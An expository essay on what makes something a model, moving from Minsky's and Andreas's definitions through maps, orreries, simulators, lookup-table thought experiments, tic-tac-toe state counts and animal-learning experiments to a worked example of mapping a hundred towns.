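# What Makes Something a Model: Maps, Orreries, Simulators and the States Inside Neural Networks

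## Models as things that answer questions

A model is an object, a drawing, a set of equations or a program that people use to find out about something else, which philosophers of science call the model's target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists among its standard examples the billiard-ball model of a gas, the Bohr model of the atom and the scale model of a bridge. Scientists also use the word for laboratory mice and for a machine that uses water to mimic an economy. These things have no obvious physical property in common, but according to one account, a person can use any of them to answer questions about its target with little effort, even though nobody worked out the answers in advance and stored them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave an early version of this account in 1965, and Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist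 at MIT, gave a fuller one in 2024.

### A map, an orrery and a simulator

The lecture *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) discusses three very different models of the solar system: a printed map, an orrery and a gravity simulation. The upper half of the map shows the planets' correct relative sizes, but their positions there are arbitrary. The lower half shows their distances from the Sun, ignoring size and placing them in a straight line that the real planets almost never form. A reader (from here on, any person, program or part of a machine that gets answers out of a model) can use the map to estimate how many Earths would fit inside Jupiter's red spot, or how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is. Neither answer appears on the map, so the reader works it out by measuring a couple of lengths and doing a little arithmetic.

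The map gives no help with where the planets are tonight or where they will be in three weeks. It is a static model, one that covers a target's fixed features or its condition at one moment. For questions about motion a reader can turn to an orrery, a mechanical device in which a crank drives small planets around a small Sun and keeps their relative positions right. Turning the crank until the planets fall into line, and counting the turns, gives the date of the next alignment. An orrery is a dynamic model: it has a rule, in this case cut into its gears, that carries one state of the target into a later one. (A state is a description of the target at one moment that suffices for the questions at hand.)

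But the gears also fix the size and shape of every orbit, so the orrery cannot be used to answer counterfactual questions, that is, questions about what would happen if some fact about the target were different. Someone who wanted to know what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places would have to work out the new orbits by other means before building gears for them, and would then already have the answer.

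A gravity simulator removes this limit. The program starts from the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies, computes the pull between every pair, moves each body a short step and repeats. Physicists call this an N-body simulation, where N is the number of bodies. The reader can change a mass or a starting position and run the program again. From here on, "simulator" means a dynamic model whose starting state and governing conditions the reader can change. Andreas points out that this freedom requires more computation, someone to specify the initial conditions, and a more complicated language for asking questions. He says a Stone Age craftsman could have made the map and a Renaissance goldsmith the orrery, but the simulation required semiconductors.

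The order map, orrery, simulator ranks models by the kind of question they open up (fixed facts, then motion, then counterfactuals), but a later model can lack answers that an earlier one provides. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, which summarises a written version of Andreas's argument, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the travel time of light from the Sun to the Earth as a question an orrery can't answer. A reader can work it out from the map if its lower half has a scale in kilometres and the reader knows the speed of light: 150 million kilometres at 300,000 kilometres per second takes 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. Similarly, a gravity simulation that treats planets as points contains nothing about the width of Jupiter's red spot. *Models in Science* uses the classical-mechanics model of the planets as its example of stripping away properties in this way, since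 the model describes only their positions over time.

### Minsky's definition

In *Matter, Mind and Models*, Minsky wanted to explain why people get so confused about how their minds relate to their bodies. His explanation was that they consult a rough internal model of themselves, so he needed a definition of "model". He defined an object A* as a model of an object A for an observer B to the extent that B can use A* to answer B's questions about A.

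When A is the world, asking A a question means doing an experiment. B can find the date of the next eclipse by waiting for it or by turning the crank of an orrery. B considers the orrery a good model to the extent that, for the questions that matter to B, the dates it gives generally agree with those B would have found by waiting. Minsky adds that B must encode the question and decode the answer. B translates "When is the next eclipse?" into an initial setting of the arms and a condition for when to stop turning, then converts the number of turns into a date.

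He insisted that the relation has three terms: target, model and observer. He wrote that leaving out the observer's intentions leads to circular definitions or to ambiguities about "essential features". He did not spell out why, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. Suppose someone defines a model as an object with the essential features of its target. Which features are essential depends on the question being asked. The diameters of the planets matter for the question about the red spot but not for the date of an alignment, which depends on the orbital periods. Without a question, there is no principled way to list the essential features. And if the list is "whatever a model of the solar system has to get right", the definition is circular.

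The definition doesn't limit where the answers come from or how hard B has to work to get them. A book that lists the dates of the next thousand eclipses satisfies it. Minsky comes close to the question of effort later in the paper, when he asks why people cling to physical metaphors for the mind. He suggests that such metaphors bring a large benefit for little added complexity, because most of the machinery is already in the person's model of the physical world. But he does not revise the definition to take this into account.

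### No stored answers, little work

Andreas arrived at his version through a dispute about language models, which are programs that learn to continue text. Researchers had found something like maps inside these programs, and people argued about whether a map is a model at all. He answered by asking what maps are good for. With the map of the solar system, a reader can answer a very large set of questions. The reader doesn't have to compute the answers beforehand and store them in a lookup table (a list that pairs each expected question with its answer), and each answer takes very little further computation.

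Andreas keeps Minsky's idea of use and adds two conditions, one against storing the answers and one against leaving the work to the reader. Since both can be met to varying degrees, he replaces the yes-or-no question of whether something is a model with a spectrum. Models differ in how complicated a question they can answer directly, and in how much work the reader must do outside the model to answer other questions. According to Mitchell's summary of the written version, even the lookup table is on the spectrum, at the weakest end, though she doubts that it should be called a model. Minsky's definition, which contains the words "to the extent that", already allowed for degrees.

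Five separate quantities vary along this spectrum. The question set is the range of questions about the target that a model can answer. The size of the model is the amount of description that goes into it, in numbers, gears or lines of code. Set-up effort is the work of getting the model ready before anyone uses it. Question effort is the extra work, by model and reader together, needed to get each answer once the model is ready. Accuracy is how closely the answers agree with the target.

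A model's size should be judged against the set of questions it answers. The lower half of Andreas's map amounts to eight numbers, one distance for each planet. Eight planets form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so those eight numbers are enough to answer 28 questions about how much farther out one planet is than another, and another 28 about how many times farther. A list of all the answers would need 56 numbers. This is a very modest form of compression, and the gap between the size of the model and the size of the list widens as the number of objects grows.

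The work of setting up a model trades off against the work of answering each question. If setup takes an amount of work S and each question then takes q, answering n questions takes S + nq in total, or S/n + q per answer. Taking a year to build an orrery makes sense if it will be used to find ten thousand dates, but not if it will be used to find only one. Precomputation, which means working out and storing answers before anyone asks for them, reduces q towards the effort of looking up an answer, but S then grows with every question the list has to cover.

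The effort of answering a question with a model includes translating the model's output back into a claim about the target, which is easy to overlook. *Models in Science* gives the example of engineers who tow a 1:100 scale model of a ship through water to learn what resistance the real ship will meet. They cannot multiply the measured force by a hundred, because the relation between the two resistances is complicated and nonlinear, and finding it can take a thorough study of its own.

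How accurate a model must be depends on the question. Weisberg (2016), in *Modeling*, discusses a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling built from a chessboard, dimes and nickels. The coins stand for households of two groups, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square whenever fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. In a computer version on a 51 by 51 grid, households with this mild preference usually end up with about 70 per cent of their neighbours like themselves. The board shouldn't be expected to match the streets of a real city such as Philadelphia, but it works very well for finding out whether weak preferences can produce strong segregation. Weisberg reports that almost none of the friends he asked had guessed the result. He distinguishes two standards that a modeller may apply. The first, which is what accuracy means here, is how closely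 the model's output must match the target's behaviour. The second is how closely its inner workings must match the causes at work in the target.

### Shared structure or licensed inferences

The idea of a model in the head is older than Minsky's paper. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a small-scale model of the outside world, on which it can try out actions before performing them. Minsky cites him for the suggestion that the machinery of such a model might do symbolic calculation and still look, when viewed through the right code, like an analogue of the thing it models. Craik's model resembles the world in its structure, and the organism uses it to draw conclusions about the world. Philosophers later separated these two ideas. Which of them makes the model a representation?

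In 1991, Chris Swoyer used the term "surrogative reasoning" for reasoning about one thing by way of another, which he explained by the structure the two share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) groups him with philosophers who explain such reasoning by a structure-preserving mapping between model and target. The strictest such mapping is an isomorphism. It pairs each object on one side with exactly one object on the other, so that a relation holds between objects on one side exactly when the corresponding relation holds between their partners. For instance, if each planet is paired with its mark in the lower half of the map, one planet is farther from the Sun than another exactly when its mark is farther along the line. Swoyer used a looser mapping. Both kinds of mapping are attractive because they explain why a conclusion about the marks carries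 over to the planets.

Shared structure is too common to determine what a model represents. The inverse-square law that describes gravity also describes the attraction between electric charges and the fading of light with distance, and a pendulum has the same mathematical form as a certain electric circuit. The form alone doesn't determine which of these a given set of equations is about. Mathematicians had studied non-Euclidean geometries long before Einstein used them, and if matching structure were enough for representation, Riemann would deserve the credit for general relativity. A strict structural account also rules out bad models. An orrery with one badly cut gear does not match the planets, so on this account it is not a model of them at all, although most people would call it a poor model.

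Defenders of the structural view reply that a model represents its target when someone uses it to do so and hypothesizes that the two share a structure. The hypothesis can be false, so a bad orrery can still be a model, and the person's choice settles what the model is about. The encyclopedia objects that this reply no longer explains representation by structure, because the person's intention now makes the thing a representation and shared structure has become a standard of accuracy. That seems fair. Weisberg reaches a similar conclusion. He defines a model as a structure together with an interpretation, because an exponential curve alone doesn't determine whether it stands for a growing population or a nuclear chain reaction. Shared structure still matters to the question-answering account, though less centrally, because it is usually why a small object can yield many correct answers.

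Inferential accounts start from the conclusions that people draw from models. Mauricio Suárez proposed in 2004 that A represents B only if A points its users towards B and allows competent and informed users to draw inferences about B. He declines to add further conditions. The standard complaint, which Gabriele Contessa made in 2007, is that this doesn't explain how users can draw those inferences, or why one can learn about Mars from brass gears but not from a teapot. Suárez replies that a theory of representation shouldn't be expected to explain this, because no single deeper relation underlies all the different things scientists do with models. He defends this position at book length in *Inference and Representation* and compares it with theories of truth on which the word "true" doesn't stand for a hidden property either.

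Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, answer the complaint more directly. They hold that a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that are answers to questions about the target, which is remarkably close to Minsky, and they then say where the justification comes from. One of their examples is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra found independently in the early twentieth century:

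dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Taken purely as mathematics, these equations have a steady solution at x = γ/δ and y = α/β, and otherwise x and y rise and fall in offset cycles. To conclude anything about animals from them, someone has to interpret the symbols, with x as the number of prey, y as the number of predators, α as the growth rate of the prey, and so on. Someone also has to measure real populations to supply the values. The calculation must be sound, its result must bear on a question somebody is asking about the target, and there must be no further fact, such as an epidemic among the prey, that undercuts the conclusion. An orrery's brass gears meet conditions of this kind for the planets, but a teapot does not. Critics object that interpreting the symbols already relies on the notion of one thing standing for another, which the account set out to explain, and the dispute continues.

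None of these accounts covers how much work an inference takes. Newton's law of gravity and the masses, positions and velocities of the Sun and planets on one date would fit on a sheet of paper. A competent reader with unlimited patience could draw from that sheet every conclusion that a gravity simulator yields from the same numbers, so on an inferential account the two have equal standing. But a person who wants to know where Mars will be in ten years would have to do thousands of steps of arithmetic with the sheet and almost none with the simulator. A condition on the amount of work captures that difference. Together with the rule against stored answers, it also distinguishes the simulator from a printed list of future positions, which licenses one inference per entry.

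One can grant that the work needed to get an answer has nothing to do with what a representation is. Suárez (2010), in *Scientific Representation*, distinguishes the question of what constitutes representation from the pragmatic question of what allows a model to do its job in a particular use, and the amount of work clearly belongs with the second. The sheet of paper represents the solar system as truly as the simulator does. The requirement of little work concerns which representations count as models in Minsky's sense, which included use from the start. A harder problem is that "little work" has no obvious threshold, and Andreas gives none. The natural yardstick is how much work the answer would take without the model, either by observing the target or by calculating from scratch. By that yardstick, the same device can help greatly with one question and be nearly useless for another.

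### Relative to a reader

On this kind of account, something is a model only relative to someone. That can sound like a reason to reject the account, because it seems to follow that an orrery stops being a model when the museum closes, and that any object becomes a model as soon as a person decides to treat it as one.

An orrery in a dark museum still counts as a model under Minsky's definition, which concerns what B *can* use, because B can use the orrery tomorrow. Once the reader's questions and abilities are fixed, whether an object yields the right answers, and with how much effort, is a matter of fact. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen argued in 2006 that a salt shaker on a dinner table can represent Madagascar if somebody stipulates that it does. Perhaps it can, but no stipulation will help a person use the salt shaker to find the length of Madagascar's coast. Because the reader's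 abilities matter, the account does imply that a chart on a logarithmic scale is a worse model for someone who cannot read such scales, which seems correct.

Hilary Putnam described a more awkward case. An ant crawling across the sand happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Putnam held that the ant has not drawn Churchill. On Minsky's wording, though, the line might well count as a model of Churchill's profile, since an observer could read the shape of his chin from it. Khalifa and colleagues can resist this conclusion because, in their account, a scientific community establishes the justification for an inference through argument and review. No one has any reason to trust the line in the sand except by comparing it with Churchill, and anyone who can do that doesn't need the line. Their standard is stricter than Minsky's, and it gives the reader's role to a group with shared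 methods instead of a single person. For an orrery or a map, the two standards usually give the same result.

Definitions of a model as something that answers questions are harder to apply when the model is inside a brain or a machine, where no person reads it. Minsky dealt with this by taking the role of observer himself. When a man answers questions about the world, those of us watching attribute the ability to some mechanism inside him. Mitchell says that what acts as the user of a model inside our heads or a machine is an ill-understood puzzle. One workable answer is that another part of the same system reads the model. But Minsky warned against expecting a clean boundary between the part that holds the knowledge and the part that encodes questions and decodes answers, because encoding and decoding also take some knowledge. This is a good reason to define the work of answering a question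 as the combined work of model and reader. That total doesn't depend on where we draw the line between them, which may be partly a matter of convention.

### Three uses of "world model"

The phrase "world model" has no single agreed definition, as Mitchell notes, and people who work on neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) use it in at least three ways. Some mean an internal representation of the state of the world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a World Model* (2025) defines the phrase in this sense, by what is inside a network, and does not take perfect performance as proof of a world model. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, a world model is a system that takes the current state and an action and computes something from which one can predict the next state. The phrase now also covers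 systems that generate scenes for a person or a program to explore. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), a company's attempt to clarify the vocabulary, calls systems that take in actions and produce observations "renderers". It distinguishes them from simulators, which have to follow the laws of physics, and from planners, which output actions.

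## Stored answers, and readers who do all the work

Something can meet one of Andreas's two conditions (no stored answers, and little work for the reader) and fail the other. A book of eclipse dates leaves its reader almost nothing to do, but it stores answers, because an astronomer worked out every date before the book was printed. Some philosophers have argued that a reader can interpret the changes inside a rock as any calculation. The rock stores no answers, but the reader has to do the whole calculation to arrive at the interpretation.

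### A list of every sensible conversation

The best-known imaginary lookup table comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block wanted to refute the view that being able to converse sensibly is all there is to intelligence, which he traced to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its typed replies. He noted that people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. He imagined a large, clever team listing every such conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

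When someone types sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block credited this machine with "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than the process behind it, shows this.

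The list is an excellent model of Aunt Bertha under Minsky's definition, since an observer can use it to answer any question of the form "What would she say to this?" Under Andreas's account it is at best the weakest kind of model, because every answer was on the list before anyone asked. Neither verdict depends on whether the machine is intelligent. Block describes another device that predicts what a person's fingers will type by computing the motion of every particle in the person's body, starting from each particle's position, velocity and charge. He suspects that this device isn't intelligent either, though he admits that his argument is incomplete. But it is plainly a simulator of the person, and a reader could use it for conversations that no programmer had anticipated.

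Block himself raised the objection about the list's size. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the list has (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He said his critics could require the machine to avoid this kind of exponential growth, but they would then be admitting that the inner process matters. That seems right, and it isn't a problem for someone defining "model", because a condition against stored answers is explicitly a condition on how the answers are produced.

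### Adding twenty numbers

The computer scientist Hector Levesque thought this talk of logical possibility distracted people from what real tables can do. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), he replaced conversation with a much simpler task. A person who cannot add sits in a room with a book of instructions, receives a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to pass back the sum.

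Book A is a lookup table. The first number on the sheet picks one of ten billion chapters, the second picks one of ten billion sections in that chapter, and so on through twenty levels, until the reader reaches a page with the sum printed on it. Each level multiplies the number of entries by 10^10, so the book contains (10^10)^20 = 10^200 sums. Levesque generously assumes that the universe has 10^100 atoms, but each atom would still have to hold 10^100 sums. Printing only some of the book doesn't help. When he wrote, the largest device anyone could build would have held about 10^20 entries, so the chance that it included a random sheet of numbers was 1 in 10^180.

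Book B is a pamphlet. It has a ten-by-ten table with the 100 sums of single digits, and instructions for working down each column and carrying into the next. Adding one digit to a three-digit running total takes three lookups. With twenty digits in each of ten columns, the whole job takes 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 lookups. The reader of Book A has to find the right place only twenty times, once per level. The reader of Book B does about thirty times as many lookups, but the book is smaller by a factor of 10^198. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes the reverse tradeoff, in which enough memory can reduce the computing or inferring to a minimum.

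Levesque says that someone who memorised Book B would have learned to add, even if they had never heard of arithmetic. He then argues that if nobody can fake twenty-number addition with a table, nobody can fake an unrestricted conversation in Chinese that way either, so a person who had memorised a working book of Chinese replies would understand Chinese. This step is less secure, because we can inspect Book B and recognise the method of addition, but nobody has a book for Chinese to inspect.

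Block and Levesque disagree less than they seem to. Block is right that correct answers alone don't define the difference between a table and something better, since one can describe a table that gives all the same answers. But Levesque's counting shows that correct answers can be strong evidence of it. A device of ordinary size that correctly sums any sheet of twenty numbers can't be consulting Book A.

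In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2011) reports an argument made by many critics of the philosopher John Searle. They said that we could explain how a compact, efficient program conversed like a person only by supposing that it contained representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson found the argument extremely interesting but was reluctant to make a mind's existence depend on a growth rate. The growth rate is, however, what one needs to know to answer the narrower question of whether something is a lookup table.

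### Tic-tac-toe by moves and by positions

Addition becomes compact because the reader can split it into columns. In other cases, the saving comes from discarding information. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a World Model*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) mention a program that predicts the next state of a tic-tac-toe board by looking up the sequence of moves so far. They write that it would never make a mistake, but that it seems unhelpful to say it has a model of the game. Tic-tac-toe is small enough that anyone can count exactly how many unnecessary entries such a program stores.

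A table with one entry for each possible sequence of moves needs 549,946 entries, if we count the empty board. A table with one entry for each possible position needs 5,478. Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, got both figures from a program that plays out every game. Counting by hand, one move at a time, gives the same totals:

| Marks on the board | Move sequences | Positions |
|---|---|---|
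| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 72 | 72 |
| 3 | 504 | 252 |
| 4 | 3,024 | 756 |
| 5 | 15,120 | 1,260 |
| 6 | 54,720 | 1,520 |
| 7 | 148,176 | 1,140 |
| 8 | 200,448 | 390 |
| 9 | 127,872 | 78 |
| Total | 549,946 | 5,478 |

Up to the fifth move, the number of sequences is 9 × 8 × 7 and so on. After that, we leave out games that have already ended. X can complete a line on the fifth move in 8 × 6 × 30 = 1,440 ways, because there are eight lines, six orders in which to fill each one, and 6 × 5 ways for O to have placed two marks elsewhere. That leaves 13,680 games in progress, each with four possible next moves, so there are 4 × 13,680 = 54,720 sequences of six moves.

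We ignore the order of the moves when counting positions. With six marks on the board, there are 84 ways to choose three squares for X and 20 ways to choose three of the remaining six for O, which makes 1,680 positions. In 160 of these, X already has a line, so O could not have made the last move. That leaves 1,520. Each can arise through 36 sequences, because X's three moves could have come in any of six orders and so could O's. The table of sequences therefore has 36 entries for each of these entries in the table of positions.

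Merging those entries loses nothing that matters for the rest of the game, because the free squares, the player to move and the lines either player can still complete are the same however the marks got there. The position is therefore a state in the sense defined earlier, and the compression comes entirely from using it. What counts as a state depends on the rules. In chess, the arrangement of the pieces isn't quite enough, because a king that has moved and returned to its square can no longer castle.

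Someone using the table of positions only has to keep a nine-square drawing of the board and add one mark per move. That drawing, together with the rules for marking it, is a much better candidate for a model of the game than either table. A person can look at it to see whether the centre is free or O is about to win, even though nobody wrote down either answer.

A table of recommended moves does not need entries for finished games. Lomont counts 255,168 sequences that end a game, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* (1991) lists the 958 final positions. Without these, a table of sequences has 294,778 entries and a table of positions has 4,520, about 65 times fewer.

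Lomont shrinks his tables further. If the reader rotates or reflects the board before looking it up, and reverses that change afterwards, only 765 positions remain. He also found a table of 96 entries that is enough to avoid ever losing. Unlike the first reduction, this one leaves positions out. The table recommends a single move each time, so it can omit the many positions that a program following it never reaches. A reader who wanted the best move in a position from someone else's game would often find nothing. A reader can also do without stored recommendations by searching through every continuation on each turn. From the empty board, Lomont's simplest search visits 549,946 nodes, exactly the size of the table of sequences, so the reader has to repeat the work that the table would have saved.

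### Small tables that are complete

Whether a lookup table is a model doesn't depend on its size, as Levesque himself shows. His Book D stores the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers, 10,000 entries, and adds two columns at a time. Book C relies on a device that holds the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, 10^20 entries. He counts both as ways of adding because they use the same method as Book B with larger "digits". In binary, the same method would need a table with only four entries.

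Levesque reaches the opposite conclusion about someone who uses the same enormous device only to add two ten-digit numbers in one step, saying that this person is just looking up answers. He thinks we normally want someone who can add to have a general competence. Book B could cover lists of any length with perhaps one more page, whereas Book A would need a new entry for every new question.

A simpler way to draw the line is to compare the number of stored entries with the number of questions they serve. In Book C, 10^20 entries serve 10^200 questions. When the task is to add only two numbers, 10^20 entries serve 10^20 questions, so each answer needs its own entry. By this measure, a small table that covers every question is still a lookup table. The ten-by-ten table of digit sums is complete, accurate and tiny, but for someone who only needs to add two digits, it is a list of stored answers.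 A printed table of planetary positions is also a lookup table, even if astronomers produced it with a simulator. When the questions are few and known in advance, a table may be the best choice.

The same object can also be a list of answers to some questions and a model for others. The map of the solar system is a list for someone who asks how far Saturn is from the Sun, but a model for someone who asks how much farther out Saturn is than Mercury. Likewise, the digit table in Book B is part of a method that covers 10^200 sheets of numbers. So whether an object is a lookup table depends on the questions being asked, not only on the object itself.

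Even a question whose answer is in the table can take a lot of work if the table isn't arranged for it. Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly check that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few could quickly give the prime factors of 1,591, although the two questions seem to have the same content. In a multiplication table arranged by pairs of factors, finding the product of 43 and 37 takes one lookup, but finding which pair gives 1,591 means searching through the entries. Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge is an ability to answer a large family of questions in a reasonable amount of time, which is very close to what Andreas wants from a model.

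### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

If the reader can do unlimited work, almost anything can pass for a model. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary object such as a rock carries out every simple computation. As its atoms jostle, the rock passes through a series of distinct physical states, say r1, r2, r3 and r4. Suppose a machine alternates between two settings, A, B, A, B. If we define A as "the rock is in r1 or r3" and B as "the rock is in r2 or r4", the rock goes through the machine's steps. John Searle similarly said that the wall behind his desk must contain some pattern of molecular movement with the same structure as the word processor WordStar. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer.

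Putnam's labels cover only the states that the rock passed through. David Chalmers objected in 1996 that a real computer would also have responded correctly to inputs it never received, whereas Putnam's labelling leaves that undetermined. Aaronson's version of the argument covers a range of inputs, so it is harder to dismiss. Suppose the laws of physics carry each of a waterfall's n starting states s₁, …, sₙ to its own final state t₁, …, tₙ. For any rule σ that rearranges the numbers from 1 to n, such as one that encodes good chess moves, we can label each starting state sᵢ with i and its final state tᵢ with σ(i). Under these labels, the waterfall takes every input to the correct output.

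Aaronson replies by asking how anyone would use the waterfall to play chess. The player would need efficient ways to turn a chess position into a starting state of the waterfall and to turn the final state back into a move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem itself and make no real use of the water. More exactly, he conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall can be replaced by one that plays equally well, needs similar time and memory, and never consults it. He has no proof, since that would require detailed knowledge of the physics, but it is hard to see how the conjecture could be false. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) accepts the reply for the same reason.

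To write σ(i) on the final state tᵢ, somebody must already know σ(i). They must either work out all n answers beforehand and keep them in a list, or work out the one they need when the question comes up. In the first case the waterfall is a lookup table, which the rule against stored answers excludes. In the second the reader does as much work as they would without the waterfall, which a cap on the work per question excludes. Both conditions are necessary, because someone could get around either one alone by switching to the other method.

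Minsky pointed out that a reader of an orrery also has to encode and decode, but these steps are easy and don't involve finding the answer. Someone who knows nothing about orbits can carry them out and still get the right date for the next alignment.

Aaronson takes a lesson from his own field about where to set the cap. Researchers there often show that one problem is at least as hard as another by translating the second into the first. The translation proves nothing if the translator is powerful enough to solve the second problem unaided, so they restrict the translator to something weaker, such as a machine with very little working memory. Li and colleagues similarly allow only simple functions to read a model out of a neural network. This standard is too strict for human readers, because a patient astronomer could calculate the next alignment without an orrery, yet the orrery is still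 a model. It works better to compare the reader's work with the work needed without the object, as suggested earlier. The orrery then counts as a model because it saves the astronomer nearly all of the calculation, while the waterfall doesn't because it saves the chess player none.

### Testing an animal for stored answers

Nobody can count the stored answers in a rat's brain, but behaviour can reveal them because a stored answer stays the same when the facts behind it change. Psychologists let an animal learn something, change one relevant fact, and watch whether its behaviour changes before it can learn the new answer directly.

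Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. It might have stored a single value for pressing, which rose each time pressing brought food. Or it might have stored two facts, that pressing brings this food and that this food is good, which it combines when deciding whether to press. Reinforcement learning researchers call the first kind of learner model-free and the second model-based. While the food stays good, both rats press the lever. If the food becomes disgusting while the lever is out of reach, the model-based rat should press less as soon as the lever returns, but the model-free rat should press as before, because nothing has lowered its stored value for pressing.

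Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran this experiment in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever to get one kind of food pellet, and received another kind whether or not they pressed it. The researchers then removed the lever, let the rats eat one of the two foods, and injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Some rats came to dislike the pellets they had pressed the lever for, and the rest came to dislike the other kind. Finally, the researchers put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food.

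All the rats had been ill after eating, so a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the cage couldn't explain a difference between the groups. No pellets arrived during the test, so a rat could not learn by pressing and tasting that the lever now earned food it disliked. The rats that had learned to dislike their earned food still pressed less than the others. They had never experienced a lever press followed by the disgusting food, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

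The result does not hold for every rat. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more practice at the lever kept pressing after the same treatment. One common interpretation is that a well-practised rat relies on a stored value, which gives a faster answer that is usually correct. On this view, the rat has needed the same answer so often that storing it saves more work in answering than it adds in setting up.

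### Storing part of the answer

Passing this test doesn't show that an animal has a full model of its surroundings, because there is a way to pass it with something less. In 1993 the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan described the successor representation. For each state, the learner stores how often it expects to be in every other state later on, with visits in the distant future counting for less:

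M(s, s′) = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ · [1 if the learner is in s′ after t steps, otherwise 0], starting from s

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the future fades. The learner separately stores the immediate reward R(s′) in each state. To find the value of a state it multiplies and adds:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all states s′

This is partial precomputation. The learner has already worked out where each state leads, which is usually the laborious part, but not what those places are worth. If one reward changes, the learner can find the new value of every state with a single round of multiplying and adding. The rats in the devaluation experiment could have done this by storing the expectation that pressing leads to pellets and separately updating how much they valued pellets. But if the routes change, the stored expectations are out of date, and the learner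 has to travel the new routes to revise them.

Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people on both kinds of change in 2017. Participants first learned two sequences of states, 1 → 3 → 5 and 2 → 4 → 6. If the reward is 10 in state 5 and 1 in state 6, it is better to start in state 1. In the next phase, participants started only from the middle states, 3 and 4. In one condition, the researchers had swapped the rewards in 5 and 6. In the other, they had kept the rewards the same but swapped the routes, so that 3 now led to 6 and 4 to 5. They then asked participants which starting state, 1 or 2, was better. After either change, the correct answer is 2.

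If γ is 1, so that future states aren't discounted, a successor representation has M(1, 5) = 1 and M(1, 6) = 0 after the original training, which gives V(1) = R(5) = 10. When the rewards swap, R(5) becomes 1 and R(6) becomes 10, so V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 10, and the learner correctly switches to state 2. When the routes swap instead, the learner revises its expectations for states 3 and 4, which it has just visited, but not for states 1 and 2. M(1, 5) is still 1, so V(1) is still 10, and the learner wrongly stays with state 1.

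| What the learner has stored | Better start after the rewards swap | Better start after the routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each state | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| A successor representation and the rewards | 2 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| Each single step and the rewards | 2 (right) | 2 (right) |

Participants changed their preference more after the rewards swapped than after the routes did. Stored values alone would have produced no change in either condition, and a learner that worked forward one step at a time should have done equally well in both. But participants also adjusted to the new routes to some extent, which a pure successor representation does not allow. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people probably combine stored expectations about where things lead with some step-by-step planning when they decide. The evidence isn't decisive, since a step-by-step learner that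 was slower to take in new routes than new rewards would show a similar difference.

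## A map: many answers from one fixed picture

A map also stores part of each answer, and its reader works out the rest. A surveyor records where each town is, and the reader uses those positions to find how the towns relate to one another when a question comes up. Each position is part of many such relations, so a reader can answer many questions from a short record.

### A hundred towns

Suppose a surveyor records the positions of 100 towns in a region small enough to treat as flat. Each position takes two numbers, the town's distances east and north of a fixed corner, so the survey contains 200 numbers. If one town is at (3, 4) and another at (15, 9), in kilometres, the second is 12 km east and 5 km north of the first. The surveyor never measured the distance or direction between them, but we can calculate both from their positions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the towns are √(12² + 5²) =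 13 km apart, and the direction from the first to the second is about 67 degrees clockwise from north.

The 100 towns form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so the 200 numbers determine 4,950 distances. They also determine 4,950 bearings, counting one per pair because the bearing back differs by 180 degrees. The towns form 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 sets of three, and for each set a reader can find which two towns are closest together. The reader can also pick any town in a set and ask which of the other two is nearer to it, which gives three questions per set, or 485,100 in all.

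Recording the positions of n towns takes 2n coordinates, while listing the distance between every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 entries. The list of distances is shorter for fewer than five towns and the same length for five. For 100 towns it is about 25 times as long as the list of coordinates, and for 1,000 it is about 250 times as long.

The survey is also easier to correct. If the surveyor finds that one town is in the wrong place, changing its two numbers corrects 99 distances and 99 bearings at once. Someone keeping a list would have to change each entry separately, and missing one could make the list inconsistent. For example, a list could put A 10 km from B, B 10 km from C, and A 30 km from C. A map can be wrong about every town on it, but it can't contain this kind of error, because three dots on flat paper can't be those distances apart.

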